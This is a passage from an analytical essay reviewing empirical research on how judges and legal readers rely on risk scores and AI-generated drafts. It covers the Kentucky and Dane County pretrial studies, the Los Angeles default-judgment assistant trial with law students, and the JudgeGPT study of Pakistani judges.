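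The trial's design may also have hidden some of the PSA's influence. A judge who sees scores in half of her cases may learn what the PSA tends to recommend and apply that to the other half, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how trial design choices can shift the estimated effect.

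Judges in Dane County may have been sensible to ignore the PSA. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024) found that the PSA's recommendations alone would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did. The recommendations would have required cash bail from too many people who were not going to reoffend.

A second trial of the PSA took place in four Utah counties, where judges made the first release decision from paper files, with no hearing. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the judge logged into an online system and read the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal history she chose to look up and, in some cases, the PSA. This is much closer to how a judge would review an AI draft. A judge who can't see or question the defendant has less information of her own to weigh against the algorithm's output.

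### Laypeople and legal professionals

In experiments outside court, people also followed machine advice only in part. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, and Yiling Chen. Lay participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted reoffending more accurately than those who didn't, but much less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice led participants to wrongly consider fewer Black and white defendants dangerous, but its effects differed by race among high-risk defendants. In another experiment, by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

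In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges to decide sentences in serious cases. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested whether people there would side with a human judge over an AI. Participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband. In one version he had abused her, and in the other he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. They then learned that the judge favored prison and the AI a suspended sentence, or the reverse, and rated their own view from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). A second experiment used a case in which a son killed his mother.

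Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the judge over the algorithm when there were mitigating circumstances, because these seem to call for human understanding. Whether the judge or the algorithm had recommended prison made no detectable difference. The circumstances mattered a great deal, with an average answer of 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the other defendant.

The researchers interpret this as equal deference to the judge and the AI. But the answers would also have matched if participants had ignored both, and the study had no group that decided without a recommendation. The study is evidence against a special distrust of AI, but it does not show that anyone followed the AI's recommendation. More than half of the 3,466 participants failed a check on whether they had read the story carefully, which left 1,647 for the main analysis.

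Legal professionals seem to use algorithms more than their stated opinions suggest. Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law or law enforcement, including some judges, in October and November 2022. Respondents said they were skeptical of algorithms, but when they predicted whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When they considered a warrant based on a facial match, they relied on the algorithm more than on anonymous informants and eyewitnesses. In a sentencing problem, they used an algorithm's advice about as much as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's.

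That should make a court cautious about judges' assurances that they treat AI output skeptically. Kennedy and colleagues cite a poll of 369 judges in which 65 percent called AI a useful tool against bias that should never completely replace a judge's discretion. A judge can sincerely hold that view and still move toward a recommendation after seeing it. However, the survey respondents had only a short scenario to go on, whereas a real judge also hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer.

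### Whether a recommendation protects the judge from blame

Judges who already knew the risk levels still changed their decisions when Kentucky added a recommendation, so the recommendation must have done more than inform them. Albright argues that it reduced the blame judges face for mistakes. Critics will blame a judge if someone she releases commits a crime, but nobody can prove that she jailed someone unnecessarily. A recommendation to release lets her shift some of that blame to the legislature.

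In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge requires money when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of blame

Suppose a defendant has a 50 percent chance of staying in jail if the judge requires money bail, and she would receive 3 units of criticism for detaining him. Her expected criticism is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units. If she releases him without requiring money, he has a 20 percent chance of committing misconduct, for which she would receive 10 units, so her expected criticism is 0.2 × 10 = 2. She therefore requires money. If release is the recommended decision under the law, and this reduces the criticism for misconduct to 7 units, her expected criticism for releasing him falls to 1.4. She then releases him, although he is as risky as before.

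The same reasoning predicts that judges will hesitate to override a recommendation to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct barely changed. This fits the blame argument well, since the defendants' risk presumably didn't change with the election.

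Albright's results have other possible explanations. The recommendation came from a statute, and judges may have thought they should do what the legislature wanted. Giving a reason for an override also took a little effort. In a summary of the research on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright makes a broader claim than the 2025 paper does, writing that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions," without mentioning liability.

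Survey experiments have also tested whether the public blames a judge less for following an algorithm. More than 2,700 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. People blamed the judge more when an algorithm had recommended probation than when she had decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale. They blamed her 6 percent more when she had rejected the algorithm's recommendation of jail. These differences were small, and in a third sample they were too small to distinguish from chance. Some respondents apparently thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up her own judgment.

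The experiments suggest that following a recommendation does little to protect judges from blame, at least from the public. But judges act on the blame they expect, and an elected judge may worry more about an opponent's advertisement than about the average voter's considered opinion. Believing that the recommendation protects her would be enough to give her a reason to follow it.

For AI drafts, the blame argument applies only where someone other than the judge can see the machine's advice. In Los Angeles, the parties usually don't learn about an AI draft that the judge has edited, so she can't cite it in her defense and nobody can criticize her for departing from it. FaXin, the Chinese system that alerts supervisors when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, creates the pressure in Albright's model. Telling the parties about a draft helps them find its errors, but a judge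 could become more reluctant to depart from it if she thinks the losing side will quote it against her.

### Whether the record rules out over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects, that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance," and that the findings should calm fears of automation bias. They point to the null result in Dane County, frequent overrides and the scores' fading influence in Virginia. They acknowledge that high-quality studies cover few tools and places, and that researchers need longer follow-ups.

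The claim that effects are modest understates part of the record. The review doesn't cite Albright's study or Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about half in the first two years. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which it describes as a small reduction. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that ratio lowers the share to about 39 percent, which is not obviously small. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true reduction may be smaller.

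The review's conclusion about over-reliance has a different weakness, since frequent overrides don't show that judges rejected the recommendations that were wrong. The Dane County trial tests the conclusion more directly because it compared errors with and without the PSA. If the PSA had increased over-reliance without an offsetting benefit, errors would have increased. They didn't, which is evidence for the review's conclusion. But the total would also have stayed the same if the PSA had corrected some errors and caused as many others.

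Some of the best evidence of judges following wrong advice predates these tools. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied cases in which officials had made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. Albright reports that these mistakes changed the sentences judges imposed, whether the recommendation was too high or too low. A judge who knew the case could in principle have noticed the error. The errors were human, but critics of AI drafts similarly fear that judges will let someone else's mistakes into their judgments.

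Overrides can also be bad decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than chance. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a later version of the research, with 62 judges, examined how the successful minority differed from the rest. The successful judges were much less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The less successful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

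Another study, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared judges with a machine-learning model and found that judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with 48 percent. Both results suggest that judges underuse good advice, so the review is probably right that they don't accept scores wholesale. But neither result shows that judges can tell good advice from bad, and a court relies on that ability when it requires judges to review a draft.

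Averages can also hide that judges follow scores selectively. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, and a score leads her to release 10 she would have jailed and jail 10 she would have released. Her release rate doesn't change, although the score changed the outcome for a fifth of the defendants. If the swaps were no better than chance, her error rate would stay about the same too. A study that measured only those two rates would find no effect.

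Several studies suggest that judges follow scores selectively. *Judging Risk*, which combined sentencing data with a survey of Virginia judges, found that their use of the score varied a lot and their opinions of it were divided. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of research on judges' resistance to algorithms, says that judges follow the same tool inconsistently for different kinds of defendants. It adds that Kentucky's pretrial tool increased racial disparities in releases. In Dane County, by contrast, the null result held across race and gender.

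*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) helps explain why a judge might follow a score only some of the time. It draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts and finds that they selectively invoked scores to legitimize punitive decisions. The judges were under pressure to process many cases quickly, protect the public, respect defendants' rights and withstand public scrutiny, and a high score helped them justify the harsher choice.

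A judge who cites a score only when it supports the decision she would have made anyway hasn't over-relied on it in the strict sense, but the score makes her decision look better supported than it is. An AI draft could do this more effectively, because it would give her several pages of reasons instead of a number.

### From a score to a finished draft

How judges respond to risk scores is an imperfect guide to how they will respond to AI drafts, because a score is so easy to reject. A Kentucky judge could override one in a few words, and the score hadn't saved her any work, so she lost nothing by ignoring it. A judge who rejects the result in an AI draft may lose the time the draft was supposed to save. Drafts could therefore be harder to resist than scores, and their influence might not fade as that of scores did, because they would still be convenient once judges were used to them.

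But the extra work may be less than it seems, because a language model can rewrite the draft for the other side in minutes. In the tenant's case, a judge who thinks $9,000 is too much can ask for a version that awards $5,000, but she has to notice for herself that the award is too high.

The limits of a score are also fairly obvious. A judge knows that the PSA is based on age and criminal history, so she has a clear reason to depart from it when she learns that the defendant has just found a job or has threatened a witness. An AI draft appears to take the whole file into account, so a judge who knows something that would change the result may assume that the software has already considered it.

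Albright's distinction between a prediction and a recommendation is probably the evidence that applies best to AI-generated drafts. Kentucky judges had long been told that most defendants were low or moderate risk, but many still required money bail until the law specified how to use that information. An AI draft that states a result already includes a recommendation, while a summary of the facts is closer to a prediction because the judge still has to decide what follows from it.

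Finally, a score leaves the judge to write or state her own reasons. She has to think of a justification for jailing a defendant whom the PSA rates as safe or releasing one whom it rates as dangerous. Even when she agrees with the score, she has to supply any reasons the ruling needs, whereas an AI draft already contains them. Frequent overrides of scores therefore show that a judge will disagree with a machine when she has formed her own view, but not that she would form one if the machine had already written the ruling.

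## Whether legal readers catch errors in AI output

Several research teams have tested language models and similar tools on people with legal training. These studies come closer to a judge's review of an AI draft than any study of risk scores. In the most informative trial, law students checked requests for default judgment in Los Angeles. Students with an AI assistant made fewer errors than students without one, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But someone who approved everything without reading would have made about as few errors as the students with the assistant. The largest trial involved 1,559 judges in Pakistan but did not test whether they noticed errors.

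### How to measure over-reliance

A judge can distrust AI and still sign its wrong draft. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines over-reliance as a behavior rather than an attitude toward AI. Under this definition, people over-rely when they accept a wrong output or delegate something they should have done themselves. A judge could over-rely on an entirely correct draft if the case called for her own decision. Researchers usually test only whether people accept wrong outputs, because they can count those cases.

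*From Process to Evidence* reduces appropriate reliance to two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. An invented example shows why a court needs both. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 drafts, and 60 of them reach the wrong result. A judge reviews them all, catches 42 of the wrong ones and misses 18. She also overturns 30 correct drafts. Without AI, she would have decided 140 of the 1,000 cases wrongly.

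| Invented example | Wrong drafts signed | Sound drafts overturned | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decides without AI | none | none | 140 |
| Judge signs every draft unread | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Judge reviews every draft | 18 | 30 | 48 |

If the court compared its rulings before and after it adopted the model, it would see errors fall by more than half even if the judge had stopped reading the drafts. Her review prevents errors in only 12 more rulings. Better accuracy therefore doesn't show that the judge is exercising any judgment.

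Agreement rates don't show whether a judge catches errors either. The judge who reviews every draft leaves 928 of the 1,000 unchanged. A colleague who changed 72 drafts picked at random would have the same agreement rate, but he would correct only about four wrong drafts and make about 68 correct ones wrong, leaving about 123 wrong rulings.

How much review helps also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a better model gets only 20 of the 1,000 drafts wrong and the judge's two rates stay the same. She now catches 14 wrong drafts and misses six, but she still overturns about 31 sound ones. That leaves 37 wrong rulings, compared with 20 if she had signed every draft unread. At these rates, her review improves accuracy only if the model gets more than about 44 of 1,000 drafts wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many fields, where people tended to make results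 worse when the AI was better than they were. A court may have other reasons to want a judge to read what she signs, but it can't assume that her reading makes the rulings more accurate.

Over-reliance doesn't include mistakes the judge would have made alone, so it may not explain all 18 of the wrong drafts she signed. If the model fails on cases that are hard for everyone, perhaps she would have got most of the 18 wrong anyway. If it fails on cases people usually get right, she would have got nearly all of them right.

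Errors are harder to count when a language model's output is partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. The draft in the tenant's case might name the right winner but award too much. Requests for default judgment suit this research better because the law lists the requirements, and a careful reader can check each one against the file.

### Los Angeles default judgments without AI

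When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, as is usual in debt collection, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6 percent of the debt collection cases filed at the Los Angeles County Superior Court. Without a defendant to point out what is missing from the plaintiff's papers, the court's review is the only check on them.

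The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Researchers, mostly from Stanford, estimated from the weekly caseload and staff hours that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In that time, the attorneys have to verify more than a dozen requirements. California requires debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them, to document the balance, the date of the last payment and every company that has owned the debt, and to sue within four years of that payment.

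Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a debt buyer a default judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a suit filed too late or a missing document. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. In 32 percent, the court should have required the plaintiff to amend its papers first. If the court grants nearly all of the 30,000 requests it receives each year, the 4 percent alone would be about 1,200 judgments a year against people who should not have lost.

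The court does seem to grant nearly all of these requests. The audit included a random sample of more than 90, and the court had approved every one, including six with defects serious enough to defeat the claim. No AI was involved in these reviews. At four minutes a case, human review had become close to a formality, which supports McCormack's argument that critics should compare AI with courts as they actually operate.

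However, the audit relied on law students working as research assistants to decide what counted as a defect, using guidelines that a practicing lawyer and court staff had helped write. Three students checked each case independently, at about 14 minutes a case, and the majority view was treated as correct. Agreement between them ranged from 88 to 100 percent across requirements. It was lowest on the date of last payment and the time limit, where a mistake can decide the case. Some of the errors the audit attributed to the court may therefore be points on which careful readers would disagree.

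### What the assistant does

Worledge and colleagues built a tool called the Default Assistant with judges and research attorneys from the court. It breaks the review into seven requirements and the smaller questions under each. For each question, software finds the relevant pages in the file, which averages 55 pages, and a language model picks out the quotes and tables it needs. The software then discards any quote or table it can't find in the original document. The model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied," only after this check, with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages. The model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced.

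The Default Assistant fills in something like a checklist rather than drafting a ruling, and the reader can look up each answer. This makes errors easier to catch in the trial than they would be in an AI draft. A judge can check that a debtor last paid on December 4, 2022 by clicking through to the source sentence, but has no such link to follow when a draft leaves out the landlord's defense.

### The trial with 66 law students

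The trial randomly assigned 66 law students to review real files with or without the assistant. They spent the first 80 minutes of a four-hour session in training that a court research attorney had helped design, then went to separate rooms. Each student reviewed up to 12 cases on a website that listed the requirements and showed a ten-minute countdown for each case. When the time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

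Students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of the requirements correctly, compared with 88 percent for those without it. They were also 26 percent faster, saving about 13 seconds on each requirement. They reported slightly more confidence, but the difference could be due to chance.

The gains were largest where the answer was hard to find in the file. Students with the assistant made 62 percent fewer errors on the balance of the debt and 47 percent fewer on the last payment and time limit, and they saved about a third of their time on both. The assistant saved less time on the debt's chain of owners, which takes more reasoning, and that difference could have been chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find it. This partly answers the verification-value paradox, since a cited date is quick to check, but it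 helps much less when a judge has to decide whether an argument is sound.

The headline accuracy figures don't show where the improvement came from. The analysis covers 204 case reviews in each group, or 1,428 decisions about individual requirements. The researchers labeled only 89 of those requirements as defective, so the published rates can be converted to approximate counts.

| Decisions in the trial | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Approving everything unread |
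|---|---|---|---|
| Defects missed (of 89) | 22 | 14 | 89 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected (of 1,339) | 144 | 76 | 0 |
| Total errors (of 1,428) | 166 | 90 | 89 |

*Counts calculated from the rounded rates that Worledge and colleagues report, so each may be off by a few.*

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound requirements. Students with the assistant also caught more defects, 75 against 67, but someone who ticked "Satisfied" 1,428 times without opening a file would have matched their total score while missing all 89 defects. A debt buyer whose claim is wrongly rejected can fix its papers or try again, whereas a defendant who never responded may lose part of his wages to an invalid claim. The first row of the table, where the improvement is eight cases, therefore matters most to a court.

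Six of those eight concern the rule that a plaintiff may not ask for more in its request for judgment than in its complaint. Unaided students caught about 11 of the 18 violations, and students with the assistant caught about 17. Worledge and colleagues describe the change on this requirement as one or two cases, but their table shows a change of about six. In the 11 case reviews with a defect that should have ended the claim, students caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. That is far too little data to show whether AI helps people catch the most serious errors.

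### How the students handled the assistant's mistakes

Worledge and colleagues counted over-reliance only when students with the assistant accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly. They found only a few such cases per requirement, but these occurred across the requirements, and they conclude that over-reliance is hard to eliminate. They also counted correct recommendations that students accepted where unaided students had erred, and these gains outweighed the losses from over-reliance.

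The students reportedly caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which is probably the most encouraging result in this research for defenders of human review. But they also replaced some correct recommendations with wrong answers. A court that adopted every recommendation unread would have made about 104 errors, and the students who reviewed the recommendations made about 90. If they caught just over half of the 104, say 53, they left 51 in place, so the other 39 errors must have been correct recommendations that they changed to wrong answers. If they caught more than 53, they must have changed more than 39.

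As in the invented example, the trial showed a large gain from the machine and a small net gain from the reader. Worledge and colleagues report that the students' margin over the assistant alone was not statistically significant. On the requirement that compares the two amounts, students did worse than the assistant would have done alone, at 91 percent against 93. But they were evidently exercising judgment, because they changed many recommendations. A court that saw only the total would not know how many changes they made or how many were improvements.

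### How far the trial resembles a court

The students worked under better conditions than court staff. They had up to ten minutes a case and an explicit list of requirements, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Unaided students caught eight of the 11 worst defects, while the court had caught none of the six in its random sample. The two sets of cases differ, but the contrast suggests that time and a checklist could improve on current practice even without AI. A trial that compared the assistant only with existing court review would have made all of that gain look like an effect of AI.

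On average, the students also didn't need the full ten minutes. Their times per requirement add up to a little under six minutes a case without the assistant and a little over four with it. That is close to the court's own pace, so the ten-minute limit is less of a problem than it seems. Worledge and colleagues expect that a tighter limit would make the assistant more useful for finding defects, because unaided readers would run out of time. A tighter limit could also lead people to check fewer of the assistant's citations. The pathologists in an earlier experiment made larger errors under a countdown when they followed bad advice, though there were too few such cases to be sure.

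Experience could change the result in either direction. Court staff have often reviewed hundreds of these files and might spot a strange recommendation at once. But the students used the assistant for one session and knew they were in a study, whereas someone who has seen it get 500 balances right may stop opening the links. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance or under-reliance might develop over weeks and months of use.

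### 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, studied sitting judges in their ordinary work. With Pakistan's judiciary, they built a chatbot called JudgeGPT, which is unrelated to the paper of that name by Ferrari and colleagues. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and could search about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. The study enrolled 1,559 volunteers, around half of the country's trial judges, and randomly assigned them to three groups:

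| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Access to AI alone had little effect. Judges with targeted training sent about 212 prompts each, while those with only the general course sent about 25. The researchers estimated that courts where more judges had targeted training also resolved more cases. They put the increase at 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent, for a district where a fifth of the judges had this training.

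Mehmood and colleagues made this estimate by comparing districts that had many judges in the first wave of training, in March 2024, with districts that had few. They could not compare the three groups of judges directly because Pakistan publishes case totals by district and not by judge. The control group began its course in February 2025, after the court records in the study end. A district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered. The researchers found that more and less exposed districts looked similar before the training, which is reassuring, but the result is less secure than a direct comparison of randomly chosen judges.

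The 6.3 percent increase in districts' resolved cases is also surprisingly large. If the other judges in a district didn't change their pace, each trained judge would have had to resolve roughly 30 percent more cases to produce it. The average participant decided 115 cases a month, so that is about 35 extra cases a month from someone who sent JudgeGPT around five prompts a week. Colleagues may have benefited indirectly, although the researchers looked for such spillovers and found no sign of them. Perhaps something else also changed in those districts.

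### Whether quality held up in Pakistan

Faster rulings could be worse, so Mehmood and colleagues examined appeals and the opinions themselves. In districts with more trained judges, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent. The drop is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, but it is some evidence against a large increase in obviously bad rulings.

Appeals are a weak test of whether judges catch errors in drafts, because a litigant may not notice an error or be able to afford an appeal. Reversals would be stronger evidence, because another judge would have examined the ruling and found it wrong. Mehmood and colleagues explain that reversals cannot yet be observed and may take several years to emerge because of delays in Pakistan's higher courts.

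To measure the quality of the opinions, the researchers used about 4,000 rulings that participants had submitted for their courses. They had a GPT model compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the training and pick the better one based on clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It picked the later opinion in 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 percent for the control group. To validate the method, two experienced Pakistani lawyers judged a sample without knowing which opinions were which. Their combined assessment matched the model's 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

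This is decent evidence that JudgeGPT did not make the opinions read worse. But the model and the lawyers judged only the opinions, not the case files. An opinion could present its facts clearly, reason well from them and still omit the defendant's main argument, and nobody who saw only the opinion would know. The judges presumably also chose which rulings to submit, so the sample may leave out their weakest work.

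Some 55 percent of the control group described themselves as frequent users of generative AI in the follow-up survey, about three months after the training. The trial therefore compares judges who had a specialized tool with judges who could use a general one and often did.

### What the judges asked for

The chat logs are the study's most useful evidence on whether judges still make the decisions themselves. Mehmood and colleagues sorted the prompts by the role the judge had given JudgeGPT. In almost 60 percent, the judge asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted the text written, edited or formatted. In the remaining fifth, judges handed over substantive work by asking what the right decision was, or by having JudgeGPT supply the reasoning or write an opinion or order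 with little input from them.

Those judges had all volunteered for a program run by their own judicial academy, agreed to be studied, and attended a lecture on legal ethics and technology. Most of the users had also taken the targeted course, where they were repeatedly warned to verify the output. If a fifth of the prompts still delegated the substance, the practice is probably at least as common where nobody logs prompts.

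The figure counts prompts, though, not rulings. One judge might delegate often and ten others never, and a judge who asks for a complete order might already have decided the case without saying so. A judge can also ask for the model's opinion and then reject it. Targeted training seems to have moved judges toward deciding the outcome first, which suggests that these habits can change. Many of these prompts would count as over-reliance under the broader definition that Ibrahim and colleagues use, even if every answer was correct. The study can't show whether they meet the narrower definition, because it did not measure how often JudgeGPT was wrong or how judges responded when it was.

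### Earlier trials with lawyers and law students

Trials in other legal work have mostly measured speed. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 American law students read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They answered factual questions about each and rated whether the plaintiff should win. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting, some saw both and others neither. The experiment took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, with a tool that Thomson Reuters already used commercially. Two of the four researchers worked for the company, under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom.

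Highlighting reduced the average time from about 22 minutes to 16, with no loss of accuracy. The summary saved no time, and students who had both were slower than those with highlighting alone. All four groups answered between 85 and 88 percent of the factual questions correctly.

The summaries presented the plaintiff's allegations as established facts, for example that the defendant "discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race." Students who read them were no more likely to think the plaintiff should win. This is evidence that a biased summary doesn't necessarily sway a legal reader who has the full document. But every student was reading a complaint, which gives only the plaintiff's side, so the summary was not much more slanted than the document itself. The result might have been different if the students had also read an answer from the defendant that the summary ignored.

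The experiment could not show whether the students would catch mistakes, because Nielsen and colleagues used only documents whose summaries two attorneys had rated ready for publication. The tool met that standard for 58 of the 100 documents considered. The researchers call the effect of AI mistakes on legal readers a key question for later research.

Among the third of the students who rated their own performance, higher ratings went with higher accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues think this is because a student could tell when she had found the relevant passage. A judge can similarly tell when she has found a quotation in its source, but she gets no such signal when a draft leaves something out.

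An earlier study of the same tool came closer to a test of review. According to Nielsen and colleagues, two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints for correctness and style. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, the time per document fell from 148 seconds to 83. In interviews, the reviewers said the highlighting made them trust the summaries more. They had to hand in acceptable work, so the researchers had no separate measure of how many errors they missed with or without highlighting. The faster checking and greater trust could mean that the highlighting helped or that the reviewers had become careless.

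The trials with more recent language models have the same gap. Nielsen and colleagues and Worledge and colleagues describe several of them:

- Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had 59 law students complete realistic drafting assignments with and without GPT-4. The students worked faster, sometimes much faster, and the quality of their work changed little or not at all.
- Choi and Schwarcz tested 48 students on exams. AI helped more with multiple-choice questions than with complex problems, and it helped weaker students more than strong ones, whom it may even have hurt.
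- Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim studied 202 legal professionals who used language models in their work. They reported being more productive, but nobody measured this independently.
- Four lawyers specializing in software intellectual property saved a lot of time when they used a model to check compliance with dataset licenses, in a study that did not quantify changes in accuracy.

In the drafting trial, average quality held steady. This could be because the students corrected the errors that mattered in GPT-4's text, or because GPT-4 wrote about as well as they did and they changed almost nothing. The exam results are a small reason for judges to be cautious, since judges resemble the strong students more than the weak ones.

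Law students are an imperfect substitute for judges. Nielsen and colleagues cite two experimental legal studies in which students and judges behaved differently, and Posner and Saran's students decided the war crimes appeal more like GPT-4o than like the federal judges. The difference may matter less for finding a fact in a document than for deciding a case. The Los Angeles trial is therefore better evidence about the clerks and research attorneys who check files than about the judges who decide the cases.

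### What law students say they check

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed Indian law students about their habits but did not test them. Nearly four in five had come across a fake citation. Students who had encountered several fakes averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of how often they verified AI citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. More than half of all respondents said they cross-checked only "sometimes."

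About 82 percent of the students also knew that submitting an invented case to an Indian court could be punished as contempt. Many of the students who checked only sometimes must therefore have known about the penalty, so the threat of sanctions doesn't seem to make people check every time. The students were a convenience sample of volunteers, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so the real rate of checking is probably lower than reported. The questions were also about citations, the easiest kind of error to look up.

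### Judges and drafts known to be wrong

None of these trials gave sitting judges the same case with and without an AI draft, and none gave judges a draft that the researchers knew to be wrong. Liu and Li ran an experiment with real judges, but it tested whether a model's reasons reinforce a judge's first view. The closest test of planted errors in professional text is still the ChatGPT trial with doctors in Pakistan.

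Such an experiment would need to be either fairly large or artificial. If 6 percent of AI drafts were wrong, a judge who reviewed 20 of them would see about one wrong draft, and 100 judges would have only about 120 chances in total to catch one. The 204 reviews in each group of the Los Angeles trial included only 11 cases that deserved outright rejection. Researchers can plant more errors, but judges who find three bad drafts in the first ten will read the eleventh more suspiciously than they would in chambers. Researchers in the mammography experiment dealt with this by showing ten correct suggestions first, and the radiologists then followed many of the wrong ones that came later.

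Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether staff keep opening the links once they are used to the assistant. Real files have no answer key, so someone would have to audit a sample by hand, as the students did with the original 188. The sample would need to include requests that the assistant marked as satisfied and the staff approved, since a defect that both missed would not show up anywhere else.

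## Whether approving another's draft amounts to deciding

Long before language models existed, judges signed text that other people had written. McCormack defends AI drafts on the ground that law clerks have drafted rulings for over a century. But some judges also signed whatever a prosecutor or the winning lawyer gave them.

### Clerks and language models

An American law clerk is usually a recent graduate who works closely with one judge for a year or two. According to *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019), clerks at the US Supreme Court research cases, write memos on the merits and draft opinions. They also talk to their justice constantly and often try to persuade her.

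A judge can give a clerk and a language model much the same instructions, including the result and the main reasons for it, but differences appear once the draft arrives. In the tenant's case, the judge could ask her clerk why the draft ignores the landlord's defense. The clerk might remember that the landlord's lawyer dropped the defense at the hearing, or admit that he missed it. A model would also answer, but it would compose its explanation on the spot, and that explanation might not match how it produced the draft.

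A clerk also shares some of the judge's duties, such as keeping the court's confidences and staying out of cases in which he has a personal interest, and he can lose a reference over a careless draft. After a week with the file, he can tell the judge, without being asked, that the result looks wrong. The model that Ho and Martin tested instead accepted a misstated precedent and reasoned from it. A judge can ask a model for objections, but she has to think to ask. A model asked for ten objections will supply ten, though, while a nervous young clerk may keep his doubts to himself.

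In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez asked an intern and an AI tool to summarize testimony about curbside voting, in which disabled Texans vote from their cars. The tool answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses, while the intern worked from one witness on one day of the trial. Rodriguez found the intern's summary more focused and thought it would have been more useful in an opinion. The intern also reported that the process could take 45 minutes or more. That testimony was in the record the tool searched, but its summary described each step of the process and left out the wait, which could matter more in a challenge to voting rules.

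McCormack's claim that nobody called the use of clerks an abdication is a little too strong. The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court* describes a book by the political scientists Artemus Ward and David Weiden, who argued that clerks probably have more power than they should. The comparison with clerks is also weaker outside the United States. UK Supreme Court judges typically write their own judgments and use assistants for research.

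### How much clerks change votes

William Rehnquist, a former clerk who later became chief justice, dismissed the idea of the clerk as a "legal Rasputin." He thought it unreasonable to suppose that an eminent, middle-aged lawyer would knowingly give up his views because a recent graduate told him to.

Researchers have since tested this by comparing clerks' politics with justices' votes. In *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, Peppers and Zorn (2008) used data on the party loyalties of 532 former clerks to estimate that clerks' ideology affected votes about a third as much as the justices' own. But a justice who grows more conservative may also hire more conservative clerks, so the clerks' influence is hard to separate from the change in the justice's own views.

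Bonica and colleagues tried to use the timing of hiring to separate clerks' influence on justices from justices' tendency to hire like-minded clerks. Justices usually choose their clerks well before the clerks start work, so the choice reflects a justice's views at that earlier time. The researchers measured clerks' politics from their political donations, which more than 70 percent of the clerks had made, and checked whether a justice's votes changed from one term to the next along with the politics of the new clerks.

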